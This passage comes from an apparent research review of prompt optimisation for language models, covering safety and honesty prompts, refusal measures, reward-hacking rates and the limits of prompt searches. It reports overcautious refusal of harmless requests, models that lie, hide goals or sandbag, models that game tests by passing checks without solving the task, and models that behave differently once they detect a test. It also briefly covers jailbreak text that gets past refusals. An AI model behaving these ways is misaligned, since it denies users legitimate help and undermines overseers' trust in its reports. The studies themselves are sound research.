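Most of the gains described so far were in helpfulness or accuracy, and Singla and colleagues left DRPO's safety scores out of their main results. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests and tell the truth, and a prompt could strengthen or weaken that behaviour.

A model can fail at safety by helping with a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one. Safety training contributes to needless refusals. According to *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), a model trained to refuse harmful requests also learns to associate harmless wording in those requests with refusal. A safety prompt may cause more of these refusals, so a fair test has to count both kinds of error.

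Most prompts in this area are also hand-written, so they can show that an instruction still helps a trained model, but not that a search would find a better one.

### What a safety prompt changes

Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, studied hand-written safety prompts and then optimised them. They used eight chat models with 7 billion parameters. Two, Llama 2 Chat and Code Llama Instruct, had been through extensive safety training, and most of the others had not.

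For the first part, they collected 100 pairs of questions that share a verb and a format, such as how to construct a false narrative to deceive others and how to construct a sturdy bridge over a river. They then looked at each model's hidden state, the numbers it has computed by the end of the question.

The harmful and harmless questions were already easy to separate without a safety prompt. Adding one didn't noticeably separate them further, but it moved both groups in a direction that made refusal more likely. The models could apparently recognise harmful questions already, and the prompt mainly made them more likely to refuse any question, harmful or not.

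### Searching for a better safety prompt

Their method, directed representation optimisation (DRO, unrelated to DRPO), tries to move the two groups apart. It starts from a hand-written prompt and changes its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the model. Let f be the log-odds of refusal, as estimated from the hidden state. The main part of the loss for one question is:

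loss = − log σ( f(new prompt) − f(old prompt) ) for a harmful question

loss = − log σ( f(old prompt) − f(new prompt) ) for a harmless one

The first line rewards a prompt for making refusal more likely, and the second for making it less likely. A further term keeps the rest of the hidden state close to its original value. Without that term, the models' answers to ordinary requests got clearly worse.

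The table shows results for five of the eight models. The hand-written prompt is Meta's official safety prompt for Llama 2, and DRO started from it. The harmful questions come from a separate test set of 100.

| Model | Harmful questions answered: no prompt | Hand-written | DRO | Harmless questions refused: no prompt | Hand-written | DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 19% | 5% |
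| Code Llama Instruct | 3% | 2% | 1% | 3% | 22% | 7% |
| Vicuna v1.5 | 51% | 10% | 2% | 0% | 5% | 2% |
| Orca 2 | 70% | 22% | 1% | 1% | 5% | 0% |
| Mistral Instruct v0.1 | 77% | 31% | 3% | 1% | 2% | 1% |

Across all eight models, harmful answers fell from 46.9% without a prompt to 9.8% with the hand-written one and 1.6% with DRO. DRO also reduced needless refusals, from 7.1% with the hand-written prompt to 2.0%. This is strong evidence that an optimised safety prompt improves on no prompt and on a competent hand-written one for chat models with little safety training.

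The two safety-trained models gave almost no harmful answers even without a safety prompt. On Llama 2 Chat, the hand-written prompt raised refusals of harmless questions from 1% to 19% with no measurable benefit. Meta had already trained the effect of a safety prompt into this model by context distillation, so adding another may have made it overcautious. Optimising the prompt with DRO removed most of the added refusals, but Llama 2 Chat still refused more harmless questions with the optimised prompt than with none.

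Llama 2 Chat may also have become less useful in general. Zheng and colleagues conclude that DRO doesn't harm general performance, but they compare it mainly with the hand-written prompt. On 100 ordinary requests, Llama 2 Chat's win rate against an older OpenAI model was 66% with no prompt, 47% with the hand-written prompt and 54% with DRO. The drop from 66% to 47% is probably real, but the drop from 66% to 54% could be due to chance in a test this small.

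Some prompt searches can weaken safety training. For comparison, Zheng and colleagues also adjusted the same embeddings by ordinary prompt tuning, which trains them to make a set of sample answers more likely. When an attacker added text designed to get past refusals, Llama 2 Chat gave harmful answers to 2% of requests with no prompt, 27% with the tuned prompt and 0% with the DRO prompt.

DRO's prompts consist of adjusted numbers rather than words, so someone who can only send text to an API can't use them. *Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Contrasting Safe and Harmful Distributions*, a 2024 paper, also optimises a safety prompt as embeddings and includes a term to protect harmless requests. We can't tell from these results how well a search over ordinary text would do.

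### Better judgement or just more refusals

Signal detection theory offers a way to separate a model that has become better at telling requests apart from one that simply refuses more. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses and F the share of safe ones:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [ z(H) + z(F) ]

Here z is the inverse of the normal distribution, which turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 16% into about −1. A higher d′ means refusals distinguish better between safe and unsafe requests. A lower c means the model refuses more readily.

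Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) used these measures on 13 tuned models in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*. They wrote system prompts for eight priorities, such as answering directly, refusing harmful requests or asking for clarification. Each priority had a vague version, an explicit version, and an explicit version with a default for doubtful cases.

The prompts mainly changed c, which averaged 0.55 when they put answering first and 0.30 when they put refusal first. It moved in the same direction in all 13 models. Average d′ varied only from 2.25 to 2.46 across the eight priorities. More explicit instructions lowered c from 0.51 to 0.44, and adding a default lowered it to 0.36, but neither reliably changed d′.

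We can convert these figures back into error rates. The last row is an invented example of a real improvement in judgement:

| | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| d′ = 2.4, c = 0.55 (answering first) | 74% | 4% |
| d′ = 2.4, c = 0.30 (refusing first) | 82% | 7% |
| d′ = 3.0, c = 0.55 (better judgement) | 83% | 2% |

The second and third rows would look almost the same in a test that used only unsafe requests. A developer who optimised a prompt on such a test could easily get the result in the second row and mistake it for the third.

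DRO's results look more like the third row. Applying the formula to its average error rates gives a rise in d′ from about 2.8 with the hand-written prompt to 4.2. The estimate is rough, partly because the harmless test questions came from the same process as the ones used in the search. Still, DRO's loss penalises both kinds of error, while an instruction to be careful doesn't help the model decide which requests need care.

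In their main statistical tests, Gupta and Tanwisuth compared system prompts with one another and left out the condition with no prompt, so the tests don't measure whether a prompt improves on training alone. They also used Llama 3.1 8B to classify the responses. A human rater agreed with the final labels on 69% of a sample of 105 responses, and most disagreements involved partial, safe help.

### Honesty prompts after honesty training

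The clearest case of a prompt adding to training for the same behaviour comes from Anthropic. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, count a statement as a lie if the model that made it believes it to be false. They tested Claude models in five situations that often produce lies:

- A question implies that the user wants to cause harm, and the model gives a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question that it otherwise gets right.
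- A system prompt assigns a role that encourages lying. These requests come from *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which found larger models to be more accurate but no more honest.
- Training has taught the model to follow an encoded instruction and deny that it exists.
- Training has given the model a hidden goal and taught it to conceal that goal.
- Training has taught the model to do worse at mathematics unless the request contains a password.

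For the honesty training, they used SFT on conversations in which a system prompt encourages deception and the model admits this when asked. None of the training data came from the five test situations. They also wrote several honesty prompts by hand. The most successful one in combination with training describes an "honest-only" mode that reveals the model's true intentions, and marks the user's question as belonging to that mode. The table shows the average share of honest answers:

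| | No honesty training | Honesty training |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 27% | 52% |
| Honesty prompt | shown only in a chart | 65% |

The prompt added 13 points after training. Without an exact figure for the prompt alone, we can't calculate how much training changed the prompt's effect. The 65% score may be slightly too high, because it is the best of several combinations and was chosen on the same five situations used to calculate it.

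This gain is more surprising because Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote the honest training answers under a similar prompt, which included the same description of an "honest-only" mode. The published training examples omit that prompt, so the procedure resembles context distillation. The honesty prompt still helped after this training, whereas a distilled prompt was mostly redundant in Bhargava and colleagues' mathematics tests.

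A set of 128 sample conversations was the most effective prompt on its own, but it combined less well with the best training method than other prompts did. The samples came from the same data as the honesty training, so the model had probably already learned most of what it could from them.

Training and prompting also differed in the situations where they worked. For the model with a hidden goal, honesty training alone produced honest answers 36% of the time, compared with 10% for prompting. Someone auditing a model can make up for a low rate of honest answers by asking repeatedly. In four of the five situations, the best honesty prompt was more likely to produce at least one honest answer in four attempts than the trained model was to answer honestly in a single attempt.

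Three of the five situations use models that researchers had deliberately trained to lie or underperform. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies a more natural case. Qwen3 models often give false answers about subjects like the Tiananmen protests, but sometimes answer correctly, so they have the knowledge. A prompt meant to make them answer truthfully has to work against the developer's training.

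One study used 10 questions to choose among honesty system prompts and kept 90 for the test, which is a simple form of prompt optimisation. The best prompt for one model asked it to be completely honest, and the best for the other described it as a neutral encyclopedia. In-context examples of truthful answers on other subjects, honesty fine-tuning, and sampling without the usual chat format were all more reliable than these system prompts, but no technique removed all the false answers.

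### Instructions against cheating in 2026 models

Anthropic also tested Claude models with and without an instruction not to cheat. *Reward Hacking*, a third-party summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, reports results on impossible tasks, where a model can appear to succeed only by exploiting the test, for example by writing code that passes the checks without solving the problem. The table shows how often the models did this.

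| Task | Model | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding | Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Using a computer | Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Using a computer | Claude Mythos Preview | 13.3% | 3.8% |

Without the instruction, Mythos Preview cheated less than Opus 4.6, and adding the instruction also reduced its cheating more. We would expect the opposite if better training always left less for a prompt to improve. The result is consistent with training making a model follow its prompt more closely. On computer tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated more often with the instruction than without it.

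The samples may be small, though. All four coding figures are multiples of 2.5%, which would fit a test of 40 attempts per condition. If so, even the fall from 37.5% to 20.0% could be due to chance.

### When the prompt is missing

A safety prompt protects only the conversations that include it. For example, according to *claude fable 5*, a copy of Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, the model responded less well than earlier ones to some users who discussed suicide and self-harm, and had weaknesses in child safety. Anthropic largely dealt with these problems by updating the system prompt of its own chat service, claude.ai, and was working on fixing them through training.

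This shows that a leading developer still uses prompts to make a heavily trained model safer. But a company that builds on the same model with its own system prompt presumably doesn't get that fix unless it writes similar instructions into its prompt.

This problem is harder for open models, because anyone can run them without a system prompt. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, therefore used a safety prompt only while training their model, VibeThinker-3B, and then tested it without the prompt. As in mmGRPO, the better prompt helps the model produce more good answers for training to reward.

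One training method makes 30 slightly altered copies of the model, scores each one and moves the weights towards the more successful copies. It also pulls the weights back towards their starting values. With a safety prompt, this method reduced unsafe responses to 200 harmful requests from 15.4% to 9.9%. With the same prompt, GRPO reduced them only to 15.2%, and the first method without the pull towards the starting weights reduced them only to 13.8%.

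Training with the prompt was therefore not enough by itself. The results come from one training run per method, and the same model was the judge in both training and testing. They also don't show how safe the trained model would be with the prompt put back.

A prompt used in training can also change what the model learns. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) trains models to admit factual errors and then tests whether they also admit hidden objectives. Models disclosed less about those objectives when a system prompt during training told them to admit errors. A prompt describing a broadly honest character increased disclosure on two of four tasks. The narrow prompt may have taught the models to follow that instruction rather than to be honest in general.

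A model may not follow a safety prompt. In Gupta and Tanwisuth's study, prompts that put refusal first raised the refusal rate only from 15.5% to 20.8%. Prompts about ignoring instructions hidden in quoted text raised the rate of that behaviour from 0.2% to 1.0%. Not every request called for these responses, so the figures don't measure obedience exactly, but they show that naming a behaviour in the prompt falls far short of guaranteeing it.

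### Recognising a test

A model may also behave badly less often because it has recognised that it is being tested, and a safety instruction could make this more likely. Ordinary users rarely add a warning against cheating to a coding request, so the warning suggests that someone is checking. The model might then behave well in the test but cheat in normal use, even with the same prompt.

Neither Zheng and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues tested whether the instruction reduces cheating by making the request look like a test. One could check by adding a sentence that makes the request look equally like a test but doesn't ask for good behaviour. If cheating falls by the same amount, the instruction's content had little to do with it. Comparing real conversations before and after a system prompt change would be better evidence, but usually only the company running the service can do that.

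### Finding an improvement when failures are rare

Modern commercial models already give few unsafe answers on standard safety tests. In Latif and colleagues' audit, three of them answered between 2.5% and 5.5% of harmful requests unsafely. At rates this low, a prompt that halved the number of unsafe answers could still be hard to distinguish from one that had no effect.

Suppose a model fails on 4% of requests with a plain prompt and 2% with an optimised one. On 100 requests, we would expect four failures and two, which could easily happen by chance. The usual formula gives the number of requests needed per prompt for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level:

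n = 7.84 × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.04 and p₂ = 0.02, this is 7.84 × 0.058 / 0.0004, or about 1,140 requests for each prompt. Detecting a fall in the failure rate from 40% to 20% would take about 80, and detecting a fall from 4% to 3% would take about 5,300.

Running both prompts on the same requests makes the test more sensitive, because only requests whose result changes affect the comparison. If the optimised prompt fixes half of the failures and causes no new ones, about 400 requests would be enough. More would be needed if it also causes some new failures.

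In the DRO study, Llama 2 Chat answered one of 100 questions harmfully with every prompt. The true rate could be as high as about 5%, so the result doesn't rule out a useful improvement or some harm. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on only 28 to 30 requests each. A model that makes no mistakes on 30 requests could still have a true error rate of nearly 10%.

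A small test is more informative when its requests cause more failures. When Latif and colleagues reworded harmful requests in various styles, one small Qwen model's compliance rate rose from 13.1% to 91.5% in its worst case. A test built from such requests would need far fewer of them to detect an improvement, but it would measure how well the prompt works on requests designed to cause failures, not how often it helps in ordinary use.

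## When the gains run out

A prompt search can stop improving scores for three reasons. The model may already score close to the maximum. It may already do what a better prompt would ask, so new wording changes nothing. Or a better prompt may exist, but the scores are too noisy for the search to find it. All three look like saturation to the developer, because further optimisation brings no measurable gain. A developer with noisy scores needs to measure more carefully, while one whose model already does what the prompt asks can stop searching.

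### Scores close to the maximum

Even the best possible prompt often scores well below 100%. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly with any sensible prompt and fails another 40 with every prompt. Only the remaining 10 depend on the wording, so a prompt search can add at most 10 points, and no prompt can score above 60%.

Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar (*RLPE*, 2026) found many questions like this when they trained one model to write prompts for another. They ran good and bad prompts on their training questions and kept only those that the answering model got right more often with the good prompts. On some benchmarks this removed up to half of the training data.

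Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, tested whether room for improvement predicts how much a change to a prompt helps. They collected logs from three optimisers on 11 benchmarks, with five models including GPT-5.2, and compared each prompt with its next revision. Across 2,095 pairs, the correlation between the score's distance from 100% and the gain was only 0.047. They conclude that ceilings are a minor reason why optimisation succeeds on some tasks and not others.

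This holds for single edits but is weaker evidence about a whole search. The models already averaged 97% on the two mathematics benchmarks, so no series of edits could have added more than three points there. After Gong and Wen accounted for the room to improve, the type of task explained only 0.3% of the variation in gains.

### Instructions that the model already follows

In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Black-Box Prompt Optimization as the Scale of LLMs*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger models benefit less from prompt optimisation. They ran three methods on DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) and Gemini 2.0 Flash. EvoPrompt uses evolutionary search, ProTeGi revises prompts in response to written criticism, and BPO applies its trained rewriter. The table shows accuracy before and after optimisation on two of their four tasks, grading the sentiment of film reviews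 (SST-5) and sorting news by topic (AG's News).

| Model | Method | SST-5 | AG's News |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | EvoPrompt | 56.0 → 56.6 | 83.6 → 84.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | ProTeGi | 56.0 → 56.4 | 84.0 → 85.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | BPO | 56.0 → 56.4 | 84.6 → 83.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | EvoPrompt | 56.4 → 56.8 | 82.4 → 85.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | ProTeGi | 55.6 → 56.2 | 82.5 → 83.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | BPO | 57.6 → 58.2 | 82.8 → 82.2 |

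They also ran EvoPrompt on several sizes of Qwen 2.5. On SST-5, its gain fell from 12% on the 7-billion-parameter version to 5.9% on the 72-billion-parameter one. On DeepSeek V3, the gain was 1.1%, with the score rising from 56.0 to 56.6, so these seem to be relative gains.

Each of these two tasks had 500 test questions, so a change of 0.4 points amounts to two questions. The margin of error for a single score is about four points on SST-5 and three on AG's News. Gemini's starting score on SST-5 differed by up to two points between the three methods, which is more than any of them gained. Most of the changes in the table, including BPO's apparent harm on AG's News, are therefore too small to distinguish from zero. The 12% gain on the smallest Qwen model is more likely to be real.

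The optimised prompts suggest why the gain shrank. For AG's News, EvoPrompt started with an instruction to identify the category of "the text", and its optimised prompts for all four sizes of Qwen called it a "news article" instead. The larger models gained less from this hint, presumably because they could already recognise the text as news.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that larger models are also better aligned, and so less sensitive to small changes in wording. Their experiment can't show this because they varied model size but not tuning.

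EvoPrompt's search was also short, at four rounds, and many of its changes only replaced one verb with another, such as "identify" with "determine". A large model may well gain nothing from such changes but still benefit from a prompt with new information in it.

### Noise that hides the better prompt

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, explain why a search can fail even when a better prompt exists. They start with one question. A search tries N system prompts and samples M answers with each, and prompt n leads to a correct answer with probability pₙ. The measured scores of the N prompts then have an expected variance of

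(N − 1)/N² · Σ pₙ(1 − pₙ)/M + (1/N) · Σ (pₙ − p̄)²

where p̄ is the average of the pₙ. The part before the plus sign is variation between responses, the luck of which answers the model happened to write. The part after it is variation between system prompts, the real difference in quality that the search is trying to detect. More answers per prompt reduce the luck but leave the real differences as they are.

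Suppose one prompt leads to a correct answer 50% of the time and another 60%, and the search samples 10 answers with each. The worse prompt will score higher by chance in about a quarter of such comparisons. With 100 answers per prompt, this falls to about 7%.

Gao and colleagues measured how much scores varied because of the prompt and how much they varied by chance, using 16 system prompts and 128 answers per question. On questions from the IFBench training set, which require the model to obey exact constraints on its output, the prompts' scores differed much more than chance would explain. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, most of the variation was due to chance.

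They then trained a copy of Qwen3 4B Instruct to write system prompts, rewarding it for how accurately a frozen copy answered questions using those prompts. The reward rose steadily on IFBench but stayed flat on AIME.

#### Why more questions can make it worse

Testing on more questions is the usual way to reduce noise, but it can also reduce the real differences between prompts' average scores. Suppose the model solves problem A 80% of the time with prompt 1 and 40% with prompt 2, while it solves problem B 40% of the time with prompt 1 and 80% with prompt 2. Either problem alone clearly separates the prompts, but both prompts average 60% across the two problems, so the search cannot choose between them by average score.

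On AIME, as the researchers averaged over more problems, the differences between prompts shrank faster than the random variation. On IFBench, both shrank at about the same rate, because a prompt that helped with one question tended to help with others.

The p1 method therefore trains on very few questions. It estimates how much variation there is between prompts on every possible small subset of questions, usually a pair, and keeps the subset with the most variation. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, which make 435 possible pairs. The search then samples 16 answers to each problem in the chosen pair, which takes about as much compute as answering all 30 problems once.

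The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3 4B Instruct on four later mathematics competitions, averaged over 64 answers per problem:

| System prompt from | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | HMMT, November 2025 | HMMT, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 47.0 | 54.4 | 40.7 | 27.9 |
| GEPA | 46.9 | 54.2 | 40.6 | 27.1 |
| Training on all 30 problems | 47.2 | 54.6 | 40.3 | 27.0 |
| Training on the best pair | 54.0 | 62.2 | 45.4 | 29.4 |
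| Training on another selected pair | 50.1 | 57.2 | 42.3 | 28.3 |

Training on just two problems produced a prompt that raised the AIME 2025 score by about seven points. Scores also improved on three other competitions, so the gain is unlikely to be a fluke of one test. A developer who had only run GEPA or trained on the full set would have wrongly concluded that a better prompt could no longer help.

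The seven-point gain is still a favourable figure, because it comes from the better of two selected pairs. The other pair gained only three points. With the smaller Qwen3 1.7B, the best pair gained at most two points on any of the four competitions and lost half a point on the last.

The winning prompt is an instruction to write down raw thoughts, including dead ends, doubts and changes of mind, so a model that already reasons at length before it answers might gain much less from it.

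Using fewer questions lowered scores on IFBench. The same model scored 35.0 without a prompt search, 39.5 when the search used all 64 questions, 37.4 with 16 selected questions and 35.7 with four. GEPA scored 39.1. The full set already gave a clear signal, so discarding questions only made the prompt less general.

#### A search that looked in the wrong place

Better measurement helps only if the search generates the right kind of prompt. In *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026) had GPT-4o mini revise its own instructions for six tasks. With 200 test questions per task, the optimised instructions averaged between 74.0% and 74.3%, compared with 74.5% for the plain prompt.

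Despite this result, prompts could still improve the model. When Krazius and colleagues left the instructions unchanged and added the five most similar solved examples to each question, the average reached 78.3%. On elementary mathematics, accuracy rose from 54.5% to 66.0%, while the optimised instructions scored between 51.5% and 56.0%.

Two features of the search probably limited its gains. For the mathematics questions, the starting prompt told the model to output only the letter of its answer, and the optimiser was instructed to preserve that format. This ruled out the most obvious improvement, asking for step-by-step working. The search also compared candidate prompts on as few as 50 questions, where a score of 75% has a margin of error of 12 points.

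### What happens with models from 2026

Many of the results on stacking come from models that are two or three years old. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) tested six optimisers on eight models, most of them recent. They used chess puzzles because a program can score them exactly and because even the strongest model solved only 55%, which leaves plenty of room for improvement.

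The model receives a chess position with a list of legal moves and has to find the best move. It solves a puzzle only if it gets every move in the solution right. The optimisers used 559 puzzles for the search, and the final test used another 559. All models started with the instruction "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move." The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved, averaged over three runs.

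| Model | Plain prompt | GEPA | Best optimiser | Worst optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 5.8 | 5.7 | 5.9 | 5.0 |
| Jev 1.13 | 7.3 | 9.3 | 9.3 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 8.5 | 10.4 | 10.4 | 8.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.6 | 12.3 | 12.3 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.5 | 16.3 | 16.3 | 14.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.3 | 27.0 | 33.9 | 27.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.7 | 31.5 | none above plain | 23.2 |
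| Muse Spark 1.2 | 31.9 | 32.2 | 32.7 | 28.9 |

GEPA raised the average score of six of the eight models, but only the gains on Jev, Qwen and DeepSeek were statistically significant. Across all the optimisers, four models had at least one significant gain. Lesort and colleagues didn't correct for the number of comparisons, but chance alone would produce only about two significant results in roughly 43 tests. They found 14, so prompt optimisation still helps some recent models.

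The largest gain was 7.6 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, which moved from behind Luna and Muse Spark to ahead of both. This gain came from SIMBA, an optimiser that compares successful and failed attempts, then adds either a written rule or a successful attempt to the prompt. The starting prompt was deliberately minimal, so instructions written by a chess player might have produced some of the same improvement.

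#### Models that already reason at length

Luna and Muse Spark had the highest starting scores in the table and gained almost nothing. They still failed two-thirds of the puzzles, so a ceiling on the test can't explain their small gains. Luna wrote about 1,500 tokens per move and Muse Spark about 8,200, while the other models that write text produced 12 to 15. Luna and Muse Spark were presumably already working through the checks and captures that a chess prompt would tell them to consider.

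This would be saturation of the second kind, but brief answers alone don't predict a gain. GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered in 12 tokens and didn't improve significantly either. They may have lacked the chess skill for a prompt to draw on.

*RLPE* contains similar evidence. Singhal and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model to read ten attempts by an answering model, see which were wrong, and write a prompt to fix the failures. Its reward was the answering model's accuracy with the new prompt. During training, it only ever wrote prompts for gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model. They then had it write prompts for other models, after showing it ten of each model's own attempts. On a set of puzzles called Enigmata, the average gains were:

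| Answering model | Average gain in points |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | +16.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +12.3 |
| gpt-5-nano | +1.2 |
| claude-haiku-4-5 | −1.7 |
| gpt-5.4-nano | −2.7 |
| gemma-4-26b | −3.4 |

The prompt writer had probably learned what suits the gpt-oss family. Size doesn't explain this pattern, since gpt-oss-120b has six times as many parameters as gpt-oss-20b and gained nearly as much. The other models had small losses, but the prompt writer had never trained on them, so other prompts might still help them.

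A developer might get some of the gains seen on gpt-oss by raising the reasoning effort instead. Singhal and colleagues ran both gpt-oss models at low reasoning effort, and they chose benchmarks on which more reasoning raised accuracy because they believe that prompts mostly work by guiding reasoning. A fair comparison would give the original and optimised prompts the same number of reasoning tokens.

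#### Information that reasoning cannot supply

By contrast, *PromptFlow* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains on a reasoning model. It divides a prompt into sections, such as the task description, definitions and examples. For each section, the program picks an operation, such as rewriting the section based on the model's errors. It learns from the scores which operations work best on which sections.

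Wang and colleagues compared QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with Qwen-Max, which answers without a long reasoning phase. After a few rounds of prompt optimisation, QwQ-32B had improved more both at sorting news articles and at marking names, addresses and job titles in text. They show this only in a chart, and suggest that reasoning models are more sensitive to changes in the prompt. But the two models also differ in other ways, so one pair can't establish whether reasoning explains the larger gains.

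The type of task may explain why this result differs from the one in chess. To sort news correctly, a model needs to follow the category definitions used by the people who labelled the data. In one example, the model had wrongly put articles about feng shui and the psychology of marriage in the "horoscope" category, so the program rewrote that category's definition. The model could not have worked out this rule by reasoning, whereas a chess position contains everything needed to find the best move. A reasoning model may also be better at applying a detailed rule once it has one.

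With GPT-4, this method raised the score for news sorting from 70.7 with an empty prompt to 81.9, and the score for marking names and addresses from 55.2 to 78.6. The score for reading comprehension, where the answer is in the passage, rose only from 70.9 to 75.2. Wang and colleagues add that the method may achieve little when the first prompt already scores highly.

### Whether elaborate prompts now do harm

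In some of these experiments, extra instructions or examples lowered scores. Developers who have built up long prompts over several generations of models may therefore wonder if those prompts now make newer models perform worse.

The clearest case is the chess benchmark, where an optimiser that adds examples of solved positions cut Luna's score from 31.7% to 23.2% but raised Flash Lite's from 26.3% to 32.4%. Examples with short answers may lead a model to reason less, though the study didn't measure whether Luna's answers became shorter.

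A prompt that helped one model also did not reliably help others. Lesort and colleagues took the best prompt for each of seven models and gave it to the others. These prompts raised the average score in 31 of 49 cases and lowered it in 16. The prompt that had helped Flash Lite most made five of the seven other models worse, while Jev's prompt slightly helped all seven.

Gong and Wen sorted optimisers' additions to prompts into four types to see which did harm, adjusting for differences between the prompts before each edit. Reminders such as "make sure to" and "do not" were associated with a 10-point fall in mathematics, and requests to be brief or simple with an 8-point fall in logic.

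The finding on reminders rests largely on MultiArith, a set of easy arithmetic problems. Accuracy there fell by 28 points before adjustment in a sample of 64, compared with 2 points on GSM8K. A drop that large on easy problems looks more like answers in the wrong format than worse arithmetic. Optimisers also tend to add reminders after a failure and to make several changes at once, so the reminders may not have caused the drop. Gong and Wen acknowledge this and describe their results as associations. They also pooled the five models, so the figures don't show whether newer models are more easily harmed.

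Long prompts can be unnecessary even when they do no harm. *PrefPO* (2026), an optimiser from Distyl, where Singhal and colleagues work, repeatedly compares the outputs of two prompts and rewrites the one that does worse. GPT-4o passed one task in 80% of attempts before optimisation, and in every attempt with a 350-character prompt from PrefPO. TextGrad, an older optimiser, also reached 100%, but its prompt was 4,002 characters long and full of self-checks and lists of banned characters.

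The evidence doesn't support a general rule that newer models need shorter prompts. Testing that rule would require giving successive versions of one model both the same old prompt and a shortened copy of it. A developer can run this test at little cost by deleting one part of the prompt at a time and keeping only the parts that make a difference.

### Gains that disappear outside the search

In some searches, the best score keeps rising after the real gains have run out. One cause is picking the best of many noisy scores. Suppose a model would answer 75% of questions correctly with any of 120 prompts, and the search tests each prompt on a different set of 50 questions. The top-scoring prompt will typically score about 90% on its 50 questions and then about 75% on new ones.

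A prompt search can also overfit its training questions. When Gao and colleagues trained on a single IFBench question, the training reward rose by 0.38, but the test score rose only from 35.0 to 35.4. With Qwen3 1.7B, training on one AIME problem raised the reward by 0.29 but lowered accuracy on AIME 2025 from 35.6 to 34.1. In their AIME experiment, GEPA's prompt included several lines about segments that run between the two axes of a graph, which are useful for one kind of geometry problem and irrelevant to nearly all others.

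Other prompts improve the score without improving the answers. In one of Distyl's examples, the task required at least 50 sentences, and TextGrad raised this to 65. A model that miscounts is then less likely to fall short, but the user gets a longer text than they asked for. Some prompts also banned far more words than the task did, so that the model was less likely to use a forbidden one by accident.

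To measure how common this is, Distyl had an LLM judge examine prompts for 148 tasks on which GPT-4o often failed. The judge flagged 86% of TextGrad's prompts and 37% of PrefPO's, though they succeeded on about the same share of tasks (84.5% and 82.4%). Adding one instruction to make only minimal edits lowered PrefPO's flagged share to 31%.

These figures come from the company that makes PrefPO, which also tuned the judge. Some of the flagged changes may be harmless, since a person who wants at least 50 sentences might accept 65. But a developer can't tell from a higher pass rate whether the answers are better or only more likely to pass the check, so someone has to read the winning prompt and compare it with the original request.

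A real gain on the test can also fail to carry over to the wider task. Lesort and colleagues had three of the improved models play short games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, and measured how much worse each move was than the best one. With the prompt optimised on puzzles, Flash Lite's average loss per move fell from 56 to 53 hundredths of a pawn, a difference within the range of chance. It also attempted more illegal moves, 10 out of 267 compared with 5 out of 278. The other two models showed no significant improvement either.

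### Where a gain probably remains

A small pilot can show whether a full search is worth running. The developer writes about ten prompts that differ in substance (one might add missing facts, another two worked examples) and runs them on the same 100 questions. If the average accuracy is 60%, luck alone gives the ten scores a standard deviation of at most about 5 points:

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.049

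If the standard deviation of the scores is no more than the 4.9 points expected from noise, the prompts may all be equally good, or the test may be too small to separate them. If it is 9 points, the real differences between the prompts have a standard deviation of about √(9² − 4.9²), or 7.5 points, so a search could find a better prompt.

When the score stops improving, the results for individual questions help to explain why. If the model answers nearly every question always correctly or always incorrectly, whatever the prompt, searching for more prompts won't help. If different prompts succeed on different questions, a single system prompt is unlikely to improve the average, and it makes more sense to choose examples for each request or to rewrite the requests as BPO does.

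A further gain is most likely under these conditions:

- The task depends on something the model can't know or work out, such as a company's rules or the way a dataset defines its categories.
- The current prompt is only a line or two long, or somebody wrote it for a different model.
- The same kind of mistake occurs across many requests, as with formats and other explicit constraints.
- The model has the ability to do better but answers too quickly, and more reasoning effort is unavailable or too expensive.
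- The score measures what users want, and the search has enough questions or repeated answers to detect a difference of a few points.

Even under these conditions, most of the gain may come early. In *RLPE*, several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, wrote a prompt, saw how it performed and revised it. The second version was usually less than three points better. The exception was an untrained 9-billion-parameter model on a planning task, which gained about nine points because its first prompts were weak.
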